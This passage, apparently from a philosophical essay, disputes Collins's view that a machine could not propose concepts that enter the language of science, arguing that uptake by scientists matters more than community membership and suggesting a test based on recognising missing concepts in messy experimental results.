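This is partly a claim about membership of a community. A model might propose a useful new concept, but the concept would become part of the language of science only if scientists took it up. They could do that even if the model did not belong to their community, so Collins needs a further reason to think that the proposal could not come from a machine. The theorems cannot settle the matter, because Collins counts mathematics among the closed problems. A better test would be whether a model could recognise, from messy experimental results, that researchers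 lacked a concept they needed.
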